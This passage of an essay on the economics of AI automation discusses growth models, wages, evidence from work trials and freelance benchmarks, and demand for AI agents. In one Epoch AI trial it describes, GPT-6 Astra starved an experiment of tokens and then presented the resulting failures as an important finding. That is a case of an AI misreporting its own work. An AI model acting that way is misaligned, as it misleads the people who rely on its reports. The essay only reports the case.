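New ideas could speed growth up further. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate implying that doubling research effort eventually makes the whole US economy about 25% more productive. If an economy doubled its workers, machines and researchers together, output would grow to about 2.5 times its original level. Each round of investment would fund a proportionally larger next round, so growth would keep accelerating until something ran short.

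Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that output could grow about 100-fold before land or energy ran out. They calculated that cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use. They also saw no serious reason to doubt that an economy could build factories and machines fast enough for explosive growth if AI helped with the building. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years, and explosive growth would need only twice that best rate. Regulation could delay growth, but they thought governments would struggle to enforce worldwide limits for decades on something so valuable.

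Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In 2021, Davidson had given a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu warned that such forecasts apply economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### If AI can do only some tasks

Now suppose that AI can do exactly half of all tasks, that both halves matter equally, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so more of one half makes up poorly for a lack of the other. People whose tasks AI takes over don't move to other work. If the amount of work done on each half starts at 1, then:

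**output = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ work on AI's half + 1 ÷ work on people's half)**

The amount of work done on people's half stays at 1. Ten times as much work on AI's half raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Output can't go above 2, however many copies the economy adds.

Increasing the share of tasks that AI can do raises this ceiling. The next table assumes an unlimited supply of AI labour and the same elasticity:

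| Share of tasks AI can do | Output if displaced people stop working | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

If AI does half of all tasks, and already does ten times as much work on them as people used to, a further 100,000-fold increase in copies raises output by only 10%. Extending AI to three quarters of tasks can double or quadruple output.

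Output also grows most in the late stages of automation. If displaced people move to other tasks, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. Small effects on output today are therefore weak evidence about the effects of full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same reasoning to answer the objection that automation will be too gradual to matter. They argue that even a steady pace of automation produces very fast growth near the end.

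A few tasks that stay with people can still prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu considered a case where companies don't trust AI with 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only a third. Output could then rise at most eightfold, and growth would average less than 30% a year if the change took longer than eight years. They thought this possible but unlikely.

The effect on output depends heavily on the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. At 0.87, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would multiply output about 200-fold if people moved to the other half, but no real supply of chips could produce that increase. If AI added nine times as much work on every task as people already do, output could rise at most tenfold. When tasks substitute easily, the number of copies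 again limits output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million brain-sized workers, too few to add much to most kinds of work.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines both effects in one simulation of the world economy. Computing power used for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and computing power used for inference increases the number of digital workers doing them. Displaced people either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good, as in the two columns of the table. The extra output then pays for more chips and research.

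In GATE, the cost per human-equivalent changes during each run as hardware and software improve, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu use a fixed $15,000. The growth rate depends on settings that the user chooses, including how much computing full automation requires, how well AI labour replaces human labour and how costly it is to invest quickly. Users can test which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but the result is only as reliable as those settings. The simulation also starts with a fixed list of tasks, and no new kinds of work appear as AI takes over the old ones.

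### What would happen to wages

Wages can rise a long way before they fall. In the example where AI can do half of all tasks, output rises fourfold if AI labour is almost free and displaced people can move to other tasks. Nearly all of that output goes to people because their labour is the only scarce input, so the average wage also rises fourfold. If displaced people can't move, those who already did the remaining tasks still earn four times as much as before, but the displaced people can earn almost nothing from their old work.

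By the same arithmetic, the average wage would be 100 times higher if 90% of tasks were automated and people were free to move. But once AI could do every task, an employer could replace any person with a copy, and the wage would fall to the cost of the copy.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, centers on whether that last step ever comes. They assume AI takes over tasks in order of complexity. If there is no limit to how complex people's work can get, and enough of it is very complex, people always have something left to do and wages can keep rising. If there is a limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation pushes people into the remaining tasks faster than the economy adds capital for them to work with.

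In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work. He argues that wages would then move towards the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. AI would take over all the work that growth depends on. People might keep some other work, but their share of total income would shrink towards zero as computing power grew.

GPT-5 used $1 to $10 worth of tokens for each hour of human work on METR's software tasks, which gives an idea of how low this limit could be. If an AI could do all of a programmer's job at that price, an employer would have little reason to pay a person much more.

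But the price of computing would probably rise at first. Suppose one chip could do the work of one person who earns $50 an hour. While such chips were scarce, companies would bid the rent for each one up towards $50 an hour, and wages could stay near that level. As factories made more chips, the rent would fall, and wages would fall with it. The number of copies therefore matters much more for wages once AI can do everything than while some tasks still require people.

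Many copies can also reduce people's share of income without reducing their pay. If AI did 99 times as much work as people for the same hourly wage, people would receive 1% of all wages. Most of the income would go to the owners of the chips, and a person's standard of living would depend largely on whether they owned chips or received some of that income through taxes.

### How well AI replaces people so far

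The results of these economic models depend on which tasks AI can do without a person. Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work in October 2026. It gave six AI models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had handed it in.

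The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the November trial mentioned earlier, tested newer models, and again no model met the employee standard. Epoch AI is one small research organisation, so its tasks aren't typical of the economy. But its staff had good reason to automate them and have partly automated one. They removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt.

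AI has progressed faster on paid freelance work, although from a low level. The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months. Fable 5 achieved the 16.1% on 218 projects, and its score would be 14.6% if the other 22 were counted as failures. AI judges overrated the work, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human judges gave it.

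In the earlier example, an unlimited number of copies would raise output by 19% to 42% if AI could do 16% of all the tasks in the economy. The true share could be much lower, because every project in the index is digital and comes with clear instructions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores on this index and similar tests would not show that AI can do a whole digital job, because the tasks are too self-contained. Most jobs also involve other people or physical work. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI on computer tasks, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

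Surveys show that people mostly use AI for parts of their work. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Ipsos polled 1,106 employed Americans in July about ten common tasks. One in five said AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common, at 7%. This is direct evidence of substitution, though losing one task doesn't mean the coworker lost a job.

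People who use AI for a task rarely have it do the whole task. Among workers who design software or computer systems, 57% used AI for that work, but only 10% had it do most or all of the work. For every other task, that share was below 7%. Workers saved time on 53% of the tasks where AI did most of the work and on 37% of those where it only helped. About one task in six took longer than before.

The time saved seems modest. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of the people who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. If they meant per week, that is 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour week. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates, and neither would count agents that a company runs without involving its staff.

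So far, the partial-automation model fits the evidence better than the full-substitution model. The freelance results suggest that the share of tasks AI can do is rising quickly, and in the partial-automation model, increases in that share raise output most.

### Would there be enough work for hundreds of millions of agents?

If AI could do every job, demand would probably not run out soon. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply its output many times over, even if nothing new were invented. People would want more medical care and better housing, among other things, and AI workers could supply them if there were enough land, energy and materials.

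Partial automation makes a glut more likely. In the example where AI can do half of all tasks, raising the amount of AI work from 1 to 10 makes each additional unit worth about one-thirtieth as much, because people's half of the work hasn't grown. Total spending on AI labour therefore falls by two thirds, and the companies supplying it earn less overall.

The time people need to check the work is another limit. If someone had to spend five minutes checking each hour of an agent's work, checking 140 million full-time employees' worth of hours would take about 12 million people. Checking 700 million employees' worth would take 58 million people, more than half of all American knowledge workers, and checking the 8 billion employees' worth that Li and Bye calculated for a cheaper model would take 670 million. Epoch AI's survey found that workers used 66% of AI outputs with few or no changes,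 so some checks may be quick, but a person still has to find the outputs that need more work.

The lower end of Li and Bye's estimate would be much easier to absorb. Their 33 million to 170 million frontier agents work out to 0.33 to 1.7 agents for each of the 100 million American knowledge workers. An Apple engineer who spent the full $300 daily allowance for Claude would keep almost that many busy. But if all 100 million workers spent that much 250 days a year, the total would be $7.5 trillion, more than the highest revenue Li and Bye calculated from current prices. Customers would probably use that many agents only if prices fell a lot.

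Cheaper agents would also do work that nobody now pays a person to do. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking the model to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of a person's time each month. The model chose to sell early news of park and water projects to equipment salespeople, and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Such a small business would have trouble covering a person's wages for that much reading. But the model had not yet shown that anyone would buy the service, and an agent that finds itself work adds to output only if someone wants the result.

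An AI developer with idle chips could use them to run more experiments or train larger models. Those models might be able to do more kinds of work, which would raise demand for agents again. A cloud company with no models of its own would have to cut its prices or leave the chips switched off. Either way, a glut would discourage companies from ordering more chips, so the number of agents the world could run would grow more slowly than forecasts based on past chip sales imply.
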